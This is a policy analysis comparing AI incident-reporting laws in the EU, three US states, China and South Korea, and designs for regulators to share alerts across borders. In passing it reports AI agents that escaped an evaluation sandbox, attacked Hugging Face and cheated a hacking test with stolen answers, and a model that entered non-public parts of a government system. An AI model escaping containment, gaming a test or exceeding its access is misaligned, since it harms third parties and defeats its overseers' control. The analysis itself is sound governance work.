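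California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, use the same definition but don't take effect until 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York matched some of California's key definitions but departed from its law in other ways. For example, the reporting deadline is 72 hours in New York and Illinois but 15 days in California. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

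Every developer of such a model must report, but the states can fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million. A small company that trained a very large model could therefore fail to report without risking a fine under these laws. There is no equivalent federal law. Members of Congress have proposed several bills to regulate advanced AI nationally, but none has passed into law.

China's main reporting rules concern cybersecurity rather than AI specifically. Since November 2025, organisations that run networks in China have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, within one hour if they operate critical infrastructure and within four hours in most other cases. Serious incidents include a leak of more than a million people's personal data or a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require providers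 to report illegal content after dealing with it. These duties fall mainly on whoever runs the affected network or service in China. If an American developer's agent attacked a Chinese company from abroad, the company would have to report the attack to the Chinese authorities, but the developer probably would not.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is the loosest of the six. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents and send the science ministry the results of their risk management. The Act doesn't set a deadline for reporting individual incidents. Its maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

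| | In force | Main trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | Four listed harms; also serious cybersecurity breaches, under the Code | 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Yes | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million |
| New York | January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
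| Illinois | January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours | Emergency agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| China | Yes | Serious cybersecurity incident | 1 to 4 hours | Cyberspace authorities, or the sector's regulator and police | About 10 million yuan |
| South Korea | Yes | No duty for single incidents | None | Science ministry | 30 million won |

The rules on sharing also differ. California and Illinois may pass incident reports to their governor, their legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but neither state's list includes foreign governments. New York's office may, at its discretion, send reports to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough that it might include the AI Office. China has one of the strictest limits. Its 2021 rules bar anyone from giving details of an undisclosed software flaw to a foreign organisation other than the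 product's maker. A Chinese researcher who had found the Artifactory flaw before OpenAI's agents did could have told JFrog but not the AI Office.

### The Hugging Face attack under these rules

OpenAI reported its agents' July attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office, but it did not have to report the attack to California, according to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which would have received the report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the agency, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", the local news site Mission Local reported.

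Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but more cautious view in July. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, which leaves only the deception category. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they tried to pass a test with stolen answers. The test was designed to measure hacking skills, not to provoke deception, so the exception for tests probably didn't apply. The hardest condition to meet was a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because an attack that caused little financial loss is far less severe than one that causes mass casualties.

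KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. That seems too broad, because the exception covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. Arnold and Llerena's reading therefore fits the text better. But both readings lead to the same result, and the same attack in New York or Illinois next year would probably go unreported too.

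American authorities may still have been informed. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities. California's attorney general opened an investigation and sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses the company of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are. A state can evidently act without an incident report, but OpenAI had already made this attack public. If the company had kept quiet, California would have had much less information to act on.

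The EU and state rules have almost opposite gaps, so neither the AI Office nor California would receive everything that the other does. The EU's rules, as the Commission interprets them, cover cyberattacks that injure nobody but may not cover unreleased models. The state laws apply to a developer once it starts training a large enough model, and their forms include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. These laws don't cover most cyberattacks, but they cover some deception that harms nobody, which Article 55 does not.

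Even an incident that injures many people may not have to be reported in the United States. In the hypothetical chlorine overdose in Portugal, forty people go to hospital, which is below the threshold of 50. The developer would have to report the incident only if it counted as a "loss of control" when the model followed an instruction in an invoice, and none of the three laws defines that term.

### Who must know, and by when

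The invented Ferrygate case can show how the deadlines combine. This version is set in May 2027, when all three state laws apply, and has a worse outcome. One of the eleven organisations the agents break into is a hospital in Chile. The agents lock staff out of patient records, and a patient is seriously injured after receiving the wrong drug. The provider has signed the Code and sells the model in the EU, the United States and South Korea. It learns of the break-ins and the injury on 6 May.

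| By | Whom the provider must tell |
|---|---|
| Day 1 (7 May) | An appropriate police or safety authority, if anyone is still in imminent danger |
| Day 3 (9 May) | New York's AI office, Illinois's emergency agency and Illinois's attorney general |
| Day 5 (11 May) | The AI Office |
| Day 15 (21 May) | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| No fixed day | South Korea's science ministry, as part of the provider's general risk management results |
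| Never, under these laws | Chile, the other countries with victims, and countries where Ferrygate's other customers are |

Chile is in the last row even though the patient was hurt there. The hospital may have to report the attack under Chilean law, but it knows only that someone broke in, while the provider knows who did it, how, and that the agents have stopped.

The 24-hour duty in the state laws may be an exception. It requires the developer to notify an authority that has jurisdiction and is appropriate to the incident, without specifying that the authority be American. If patients in Chile were still in danger, the appropriate authority might be Chilean. However, the same clause adds "as required by law", which could mean that the developer only has to notify authorities that some other law already names. Clarifying the clause would be worthwhile, because it is the only provision in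 the three laws under which a warning might go directly to the country that needs it.

Without the injury, the incident would meet the state definitions only if the agents had also deceived their developer in a sufficiently alarming way. Otherwise, the duties for days 1, 3 and 15 would not apply, and the table would list only the AI Office and perhaps South Korea. This is close to what happened in July 2026.

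### What kinds of fragmentation the evidence shows

The evidence that regional rules fragment alerting is strongest for differences in definitions. One government had a formal report about Hugging Face, and another confirmed that its law did not require one. Definitions can differ even within a single statute. SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" more broadly for whistleblower protection than for reporting. The whistleblower definition includes thefts of model weights that damage only property, and the reporting definition does not.

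The deadlines differ, so in the Ferrygate example Illinois would learn of the incident twelve days before California. The harm from such gaps is so far a prediction. There seems to be no public case in which two of these deadlines applied to the same incident, let alone one in which the slower deadline left somebody in danger. The starting points also vary. California counts from the discovery of the incident, Illinois from when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that one occurred, and the Code from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. A company that learns the facts gradually could argue for a different starting date under each set of rules.

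Incompatible forms are also mostly a predicted problem, and probably the mildest one. California and New York require four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use was involved. A company that has completed the Code's nine items could write a state report in a few minutes. Converting a state report into a Code report is harder, because the state forms don't require the model's name or the cause of the fault, and the reasons an incident qualifies under Californian law are of little use to the AI Office. If California sent its form to the Office, the Office would often have to ask the company for the information it needs.

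The last kind of fragmentation occurs when one authority has a report and can't or won't pass it on. Arnold and Llerena particularly criticize rules that restrict what states may do with developers' assessments of risk from internal use, since such information would do little good "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". New York's law allows the state to share summaries of these assessments with other governmental bodies. The California and Illinois laws list incident reports among the things that may be shared, but not these summaries.

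It is much less clear whether these restrictions have ever stopped a warning. No country outside the EU is known to have learned of a 2026 incident from the AI Office, but nobody has documented a case where the law forced a regulator to refuse another regulator's request for a report. Regulators may simply not have thought to send the reports.

The most important of the four problems still seems to be that reports stay with the regulator that receives them, because sharing them would solve much of the rest. If the AI Office and California exchanged reports, their different definitions would be an advantage, since each would learn of incidents that only the other's law covers. Without this exchange, identical definitions would help less than one might expect. California, New York and Illinois already use the same definition, and all three would have missed the Hugging Face incident.

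### Arguments for having several regimes

Several authorities that accept incident reports can back each other up. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a company reports a given incident to any one authority. If the company decides separately for each of three authorities, the chance that at least one receives a report is about 97%. Backup also matters after a report arrives, because an agency may be short of staff, overlook the report, or hold it back for political reasons.

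The decisions would not be separate, though, because the same lawyers would probably read all three laws and might reach the same cautious conclusion each time. The three states' shared definition makes this more likely. The EU's rules are different, so the EU adds more backup to California than New York does. The benefit also depends on sharing, because a report filed in Illinois doesn't help the AI Office unless someone in Illinois forwards it.

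Another argument is that the strictest rule can set company practice everywhere. A developer that must report incidents within 72 hours in New York needs the staff and monitoring to do so, and these would also serve users in Uruguay. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers will operate their models in those states and across the country. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from another law firm, calls the same laws "an emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are fair, since the states agree on what an incident is but not on the deadline, the recipient or the need for audits.

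The strictest rule seems more likely to improve companies' preparation across regions than to increase what they report in each one. The EU's broader rules may have prompted OpenAI to tell the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but they didn't make it reportable in California. A company that can meet New York's deadline can still wait until day 15 to inform California. Whether companies will wait that long will remain unknown until January, when the 72-hour deadlines take effect.

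Regional laws can also be in place long before a treaty is. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York finalised its version the following March, and Illinois followed in July. No treaty on AI incidents has moved nearly as fast. Others can also learn from early laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on how California is implementing SB 53, argues that the state's choices have consequences for AI governance around the world. But copying can also spread mistakes. New York and Illinois adopted California's high threshold before anyone had seen how it would work in a real incident, and the July attack came just after Illinois had signed.

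### The costs of having several regimes

Duplicate filing is the most common complaint. In the Ferrygate example, the provider would owe reports to five authorities within 15 days, three of them in the first 72 hours, while its engineers were still trying to establish what the agents had done. The states ask for so little that filling in the forms would be quick, but the legal review could take longer because the company has to explain to each state why the incident meets that state's definition. It would be reluctant to write "loss of control" in one jurisdiction if a plaintiff could quote it in another. California's lawsuit will probably make OpenAI's competitors more careful about such wording.

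That caution encourages narrow readings. When each law has its own conditions, a company's lawyers can look for one that an incident doesn't meet. Regulators who receive no reports then have trouble telling whether any incidents occurred. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The Office of Emergency Services took a more relaxed view and told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That position is reasonable for an emergency agency, but it means that people outside California can infer very little about safety from a lack of reports to the state.

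From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's reports will start in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. Annual summaries won't work as warnings, but they could show whether companies are using the system.

Several regulators can also give the public conflicting accounts. A Uruguayan official who read only Snow's statement might conclude that the Hugging Face attack was minor, while one who followed Brussels would know that the company had told the AI Office about it. Accounts differed even on the number of models. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and one unreleased model, but KQED cites a Bloomberg report of three. A single global authority could also get such details wrong, but people would know where to look for a correction.

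The burden seems modest for companies of this size and doesn't seem to outweigh the value of informing a second authority. The narrow definitions are a bigger problem than the number of laws.

### A common format

In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a common reporting framework for AI incidents with 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. When the European Commission issued its draft guidance on Article 73 that September, it said it wanted to align with this framework. But the guidance covers only high-risk AI systems, and model providers use a different template.

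A common format would make reports easier to compare, translate and count. It would help most if it included the model's name and version, the countries affected, and a reference number that the company uses in every filing about the same incident.

The states could partly achieve this without new legislation. Their laws set out what the form must include but do not appear to stop the agencies from asking for more. New York's office has express power to consider further reporting requirements, including information about what happened after an incident. But a common format would not create a duty to report. Even if the OECD's form had been in use everywhere last July, OpenAI would not have had to send one to California.

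### One filing for several authorities

Under a single-filing system, a report to one authority would count as a report to others. California, New York and Illinois already provide for this, but only for federal rules and on different conditions. California can accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least as strict as its own. New York can too, but the developer must send the state's office a copy of the report when it files with the federal authorities. Illinois accepts only a federal rule that also requires independent audits, so a strict federal reporting law without that requirement would still leave developers filing separately there.

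None of the three laws lets a state accept a report filed with the AI Office in place of its own, and Article 55 does not let the AI Office accept one filed with a state. Allowing this would reduce paperwork, but it could also mean that a second regulator no longer receives the report directly. If California accepted EU filings and stopped receiving its own, it would depend on the AI Office to pass them on, which Article 78 might prevent.

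Requiring a copy, as New York does, avoids this problem and would be a better model for transatlantic agreements. Article 78 binds the authorities that receive a report, not the company that writes it, so a developer is generally free to send its own information to the AI Office, California and Uruguay in one email, as long as it removes other companies' secrets and any personal data. Sending one form to many recipients would keep the backup, save most of the effort, and make confidentiality arrangements between governments less urgent. The copies should leave out details such as unpatched flaws to limit the risk of leaks.

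### Amending the state laws

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. More generally, they want companies to report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological capabilities, and security failures. Their proposal would almost certainly have covered the Hugging Face incident. To limit the burden, they suggest a simple notice for urgent cases, followed by details later, and periodic reports for less urgent ones. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate and to refine the rules over time.

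The general test shares a weakness they criticise in current laws. A company can't always know what would change a regulator's mind, and one that prefers not to report could claim that its incident was nothing new. Their specific examples are more useful, and an agency with rulemaking power could turn them into a list.

OpenAI has proposed a narrower change. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company, which once opposed the law, asked in August for it to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could defeat an outside party's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face incident would fit this description, but the takeover of the German-language wiki probably wouldn't, because anyone could already read and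 edit the site. The word "could" in the definition is valuable because it might cover attacks that almost succeeded.

If California alone made either change, the rules would be more fragmented because its definition would no longer match New York's and Illinois's. But more governments would hear about the next incident like the one involving Hugging Face. That tradeoff seems worthwhile, and the other two states could copy the new text as they copied the old one.

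SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which kept Hugging Face out, won't be updated automatically. Although a spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", it requires California's Department of Technology to recommend yearly updates only to the definitions of the models and developers it covers.

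### OpenAI's call for common standards

The disclosure standards that OpenAI called for in September, after the wiki incident, could be put in place faster than legislation. They could also cover misalignment that harms nobody, which most of the laws do not, and apply in countries with no reporting law.

OpenAI's interests are mixed. A developer that operates worldwide would prefer one set of expectations to six, and it has more influence over a standard it helps write than over a statute. If the standard set a high threshold, companies might use it to argue that governments should not go further. But OpenAI has had several embarrassing public incidents and would gain from a rule that made its competitors disclose theirs.

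Under a voluntary standard, the company itself usually decides whether an incident meets the threshold, and it usually faces no consequences for staying silent. So such a standard would work better as a draft for legislators than as a substitute for legislation. The Code of Practice is voluntary too, but it has a legal duty behind it.

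## Ways to connect regional regulators, and the states they leave out

Under broader reporting laws, more regulators would learn about incidents, but they would still need a way to warn each other. Governments have signed several agreements on AI safety, but the only one publicly known to include a channel for AI incidents is between the United States and China.

### The channels that exist

The US and China agreed on the incident channel, along with a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Both governments confirmed this on 26 September, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the US had proposed alerts about incidents that threaten national security, but that the White House's summary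 of the deal doesn't define "incident".

The details remained vague for weeks. On 3 October, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still saying he planned to propose a notification process, according to Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026). By 10 November, he was describing a direct channel as agreed, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert.

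Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that week. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). It is unclear whether either government can use the incident channel yet.

The channel may also have a different purpose from an AI Office alert. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, infers from the dates that the channel is connected to an incident reported by CNN, though neither government has confirmed this. In CNN's account, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. US forces were preparing to board it when a senior analyst caught the mistake. A hotline for such cases would mainly keep two armed forces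 from misreading each other and would do little for a water company with a faulty dosing agent.

The EU does not appear to have an incident channel with any foreign government. The European Commission's 2024 arrangement with Singapore allows for further areas of cooperation, so the two could perhaps add incident alerts without negotiating a new arrangement. The EU may also seek a global AI deal, since Uuk reported in late November that it was considering one after the American midterm elections.

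Other governments are also making bilateral agreements. Britain and Canada are exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office. Khan's *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement* (2026) reports that the two countries' safety institutes signed a memorandum in July. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers AI security among other subjects. With the EU's agreements with Singapore and Canada, there are five agreements among six governments, which could form 15 pairs. There are probably other agreements, but working in pairs normally leaves gaps.

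### One alert in three designs

Suppose ten regulators want to exchange alerts, including the AI Office and an authority that Uruguay has chosen for the purpose. On 4 April, the AI Office receives the developer's report on the chlorine overdose in Portugal and prepares two alerts. The short one contains no confidential information and advises water companies to dose chlorine by hand until they have checked their AI agents. The full one names the model, describes the text that triggers the fault and explains the filter that blocks it.

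**Bilateral agreements.** The AI Office sends the full alert to the regulators it has confidentiality arrangements with, say those of Canada, Singapore and Britain. Uruguay has no arrangement and gets only the short alert. Even if Canada has its own agreement with Uruguay, it would normally need the AI Office's permission to pass on the confidential details.

Linking every pair of *n* regulators takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements, because each regulator has *n* − 1 partners and each agreement covers two regulators. Ten regulators need 45 agreements, and an eleventh would add ten more. The 193 members of the United Nations would need 18,528.

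These totals exaggerate the burden on any one regulator. The AI Office could reach all the others with nine agreements. The remaining 36 agreements matter because the next fault may first be discovered in Japan or Brazil, and Uruguay would also want to know about it.

Bilateral agreements are easy to adapt to each partner. Thurnherr and colleagues distinguish four levels of engagement between the AI Office and the British institute: collaboration, coordination, communication and separation. Two regulators can choose a different level for each subject, which is much harder for a group of ten.

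Under **one multilateral arrangement**, all ten regulators would sign the same confidentiality text. The AI Office could then send the full alert to all of them at once, and Uruguay would learn which model to look for. This is the best result for Uruguay, but it takes the most negotiation because the most cautious regulator can delay the text for everyone.

Each confidential alert also goes to more recipients. Suppose every recipient has a 2% chance of leaking a given alert, independently of the others. The chance of a leak is then about 4% with two recipients and about 17% with nine. Members that worry about leaks might gradually cut their full alerts down to short ones.

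The international network of AI safety institutes would be a natural group to start with. Its ten founding members included Kenya, Japan and the US. But China was not among them, and several of the institutes may not count as regulators under Article 78(5) of the AI Act.

With **a common hub**, each regulator makes one agreement with a central office, so ten regulators need ten agreements. The AI Office sends the hub its short alert with a reference number and a phone number, and the hub forwards it to the other nine regulators. The developer's report stays with the AI Office. Uruguay learns that it should dose by hand and whom to call for details. If Uruguay calls, the AI Office still needs the developer's consent or a confidentiality arrangement before it can disclose a secret.

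Comparing 45 agreements with ten somewhat overstates the hub's advantage, because its ten links carry less information. That also makes the links easier to agree on.

| | Bilateral | Multilateral | Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements for ten regulators | 45 | One, with ten signatures | Ten |
| To add an eleventh | Ten agreements | One signature | One agreement |
| What Uruguay receives | The short alert, unless it has its own arrangement | The full alert | The short alert and a contact |
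| Main weakness | Missing pairs | More chances of a leak | Delay and a single point of failure |

### What a hub costs

Sending alerts through a hub adds a second delay. If the AI Office and the hub each take up to 24 hours, Uruguay may wait two days for a warning that a direct call from the AI Office would have delivered in one. The hub could forward alerts automatically and check them later, but false alerts would then spread just as quickly.

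The hub is also a single point of failure. If it is unavailable 2% of the time, none of the 45 pairs can use it for a total of about a week each year, whereas a failed bilateral link cuts off only one pair. The simplest protection is for members to keep each other's phone numbers and send urgent alerts directly as well.

The largest problem with a hub is probably trust, because its staff would see every warning first and its host country might press them to delay or soften one about a local company. An international organisation would be a more acceptable host than Brussels or Washington. The UN's advisory group on AI called for a global incident reporting system in 2023, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, but international bodies had not put one in place by July 2025.

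The other channels would be worth keeping even with a hub. The same paper describes a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and aircraft in the US reached the aviation authority's records. One central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Reports from air traffic staff made up 7% of the database and added details to another 7% that had also come from other sources.

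The three designs can be combined, and short alerts seem the best place to start because they need no confidentiality arrangements and the first hub could be little more than a mailing list and a shared phone directory. Meanwhile, the AI Office could negotiate these arrangements with the few regulators that most often need the details.

### What a working link needs

Any of these designs can fail if an alert arrives outside working hours and nobody answers it. Each regulator should name a contact, with a deputy, who is available at all hours and has the authority to act on an alert without waiting for a meeting. States have a similar arrangement for cyber incidents. More than 100 have joined a directory of diplomatic and technical contacts that the UN has kept since 2024.

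**The threshold for forwarding** should depend on whether people in the recipient's country could be at risk and could do something about it. The term "serious incident" is too vague without examples. EconoTimes reports that one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in June, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. Officials might disagree about whether that intrusion into a government system was serious or minor.

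Disagreement between rivals about thresholds can be dangerous. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the US and China have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond. One side could then mistake a technical accident for an attack.

The right threshold also depends on how many regulators send alerts. If the AI Office received 100 reports a year and forwarded them all, each partner would get about two a week, which is manageable. If all ten regulators did the same, each would receive 900 a year, or more than two a day, and might stop reading them carefully. Regulators could phone each other about urgent dangers and put the rest in a weekly message.

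**A deadline** of 24 hours would be reasonable, starting when the regulator sees a credible danger to people elsewhere. If it started only once the cause was certain, it might not start for months. But any deadline for the regulator would help only a little in the Portuguese case, because the developer's report arrived almost five weeks after the overdose.

**Acknowledgement** means a person confirms they have read the alert and says who will deal with it. An automatic reply doesn't show that anyone has read it. Suppose recipients overlook one email in ten, and the sender phones whenever no confirmation arrives within four hours. If nine in ten of those calls succeed, recipients miss one alert in a hundred.

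Corrections must reach everyone who received the original alert, including those who got it second-hand, so each regulator should keep a list of where it forwarded the alert. The correction should include the alert's reference number and a plain statement of what was wrong. A company that requests a correction should get a reply within days.

Twice a year, a regulator could test these connections by sending a clearly labelled test alert at an unannounced time, preferably on a weekend, and measuring how long it takes to reach someone who could switch off a dosing agent. Some of these exercises should include a false alert that participants then have to withdraw. The results may be embarrassing, so participants should agree beforehand on who will see them.

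### States without a regulator or an arrangement

The previous example works only if Uruguay has an authority ready to receive alerts on AI incidents. Many countries have no AI regulator, and no country is publicly known to have a confidentiality arrangement with the AI Office for such incidents. If regulators shared alerts only under such arrangements, a fault that ten of them already knew about could still harm people in the countries left out.

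A public warning is the only method that doesn't need a counterpart authority to receive it. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to pass incident information to the public and to vulnerable companies, because one software flaw may affect many companies. The AI Office could publish its short alerts on one web page, in several languages and in a format that other authorities' computers can read. But attackers could read the page too, and a small water company probably wouldn't check it.

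National cybersecurity teams can cover part of that gap. Uruguay has one, called CERTuy. Hundreds of these teams, in more than 100 countries, belong to FIRST, the association that maintains the Traffic Light Protocol. They know the companies that run essential services, and many have staff on call. The EU's NIS2 directive expressly lets European teams cooperate and exchange information with teams in third countries, though the AI Office would still be bound by Article 78. The AI Office could ask a European team to forward a short alert to CERTuy the same day.

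These teams are a good route for the Portuguese case, where a hidden instruction made an agent misbehave, and for any break-in by AI agents. They are less suitable for a chatbot that encourages self-harm or a recruitment tool that rejects applicants from one ethnic group. For those cases, the AI Office would need to find health or equality authorities country by country.

Regional bodies could reduce that work. The African Union has 55 members and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has 11, so two contacts could in principle reach 66 states. What the two organisations have in place is mostly strategy and guidance:

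- The African Union endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in 2024. Its cybersecurity convention, in force since 2023, encourages members to exchange information about threats, but fewer than half of them have ratified it. AfricaCERT, a separate non-profit, connects the continent's cybersecurity teams.
- ASEAN has a voluntary guide on AI governance and ethics, also from 2024. That year it opened a regional cybersecurity team in Singapore to help national teams share information, and in 2025 its leaders agreed to create an AI safety network.

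Neither organisation appears to run an alert channel for AI incidents, and neither supervises AI companies as the AI Office does. ASEAN's regional team looks like the more immediate partner, because sharing warnings is already its job. In Africa, the AI Office could start with AfricaCERT and with Kenya, which it knows through the network of safety institutes.

An alert sent through a regional body can get stuck there. It would be safer to send the alert directly to the national teams and copy in the regional body, which could then follow up with any teams that don't reply.

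### Why Washington and Beijing might hold back

The US government has little ideological sympathy for a global system. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Stan notes that the US has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. A hub run by an international organisation would invite that objection, so a phone list would be easier to defend.

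American officials might also withhold information because the AI Office can fine the companies concerned. A warning about a flaw in an American model could start a European case against its developer. Companies face the same risk when they report their own incidents, and systems meant both to teach safety lessons and to punish are rare in practice, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*.

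Recent events suggest that a body without the power to fine can lose access to AI models, even if it belongs to a close US ally. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported on 25 September that Britain's AI Security Institute might not get to test the two companies' new models. About two weeks later, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked developers not to share models with the institute before release, but had now dropped the request. Although the dispute concerned testing rather than incidents, it suggests that an arrangement that relies on goodwill can be suspended and restored within weeks. The AI Office is less exposed because EU law requires developers to report to it regardless of what the US government prefers.

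Distrust could also affect alerts from Brussels. While the AI Office is questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, American officials may suspect that a warning about either company's model is meant to strengthen a case against it or help a European competitor. Chinese officials might suspect the same of a warning about a Chinese model. The AI Office could reduce this suspicion by giving the evidence for each alert, treating European models the same way, and assigning alerts and fines to different staff, though the last measure would be difficult for such a small office.

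The EU could also promise not to use a foreign regulator's alert as evidence for a fine. A complete ban on using the alert would be hard to accept, since officials can't forget that a company has broken the law, but EU competition law offers a compromise. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the Court of Justice held that national authorities could not use certain information from the Commission as evidence, but didn't have to suffer "acute amnesia" and could consider it when deciding whether to open their own case. Under a similar rule, the AI Office could follow up an American alert with its own request to the developer. That would protect the US less than a full ban, but would probably be enough for alerts about urgent dangers.

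The US would gain information about Chinese models in return. Bessent told Axios that many Chinese models are 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones and available anywhere without guardrails. The AI Office should receive serious incident reports about the most capable Chinese models on the EU market, and the US government may have no other formal way to get these reports.

China has its own reasons to hold back. Its law restricts what people may tell foreign organisations about undisclosed software flaws, and a report that a Chinese model had caused harm abroad could hurt exports. According to Huxiu, Beijing also insists on reciprocity in the talks with Washington and doesn't want one side alone to decide which incidents are serious enough for an alert. It would probably object just as much to a threshold copied from the AI Act.

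But China also has something to learn from other countries. Brown reports that Bessent mentioned an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and that Bessent thought it had helped convince the Chinese government of how powerful the technology is. China's 2025 action plan on AI governance supports sharing information about threats globally, though *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* says it is uncertain how China will carry this out. EconoTimes cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who suggests that the US and China begin by sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. The EU could offer China the same kind of information in short alerts.

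If the EU demanded an equal number of warnings in return, it would exclude the countries with the fewest to send. Uruguay might send one alert for every fifty it received. It would be fairer to require each member to answer its phone, protect what it receives and pass on whatever it learns. The EU would still benefit, because criminals can exploit the same fault in Lisbon as in Montevideo, and a Uruguayan engineer may be the first to notice that a developer's filter doesn't work.
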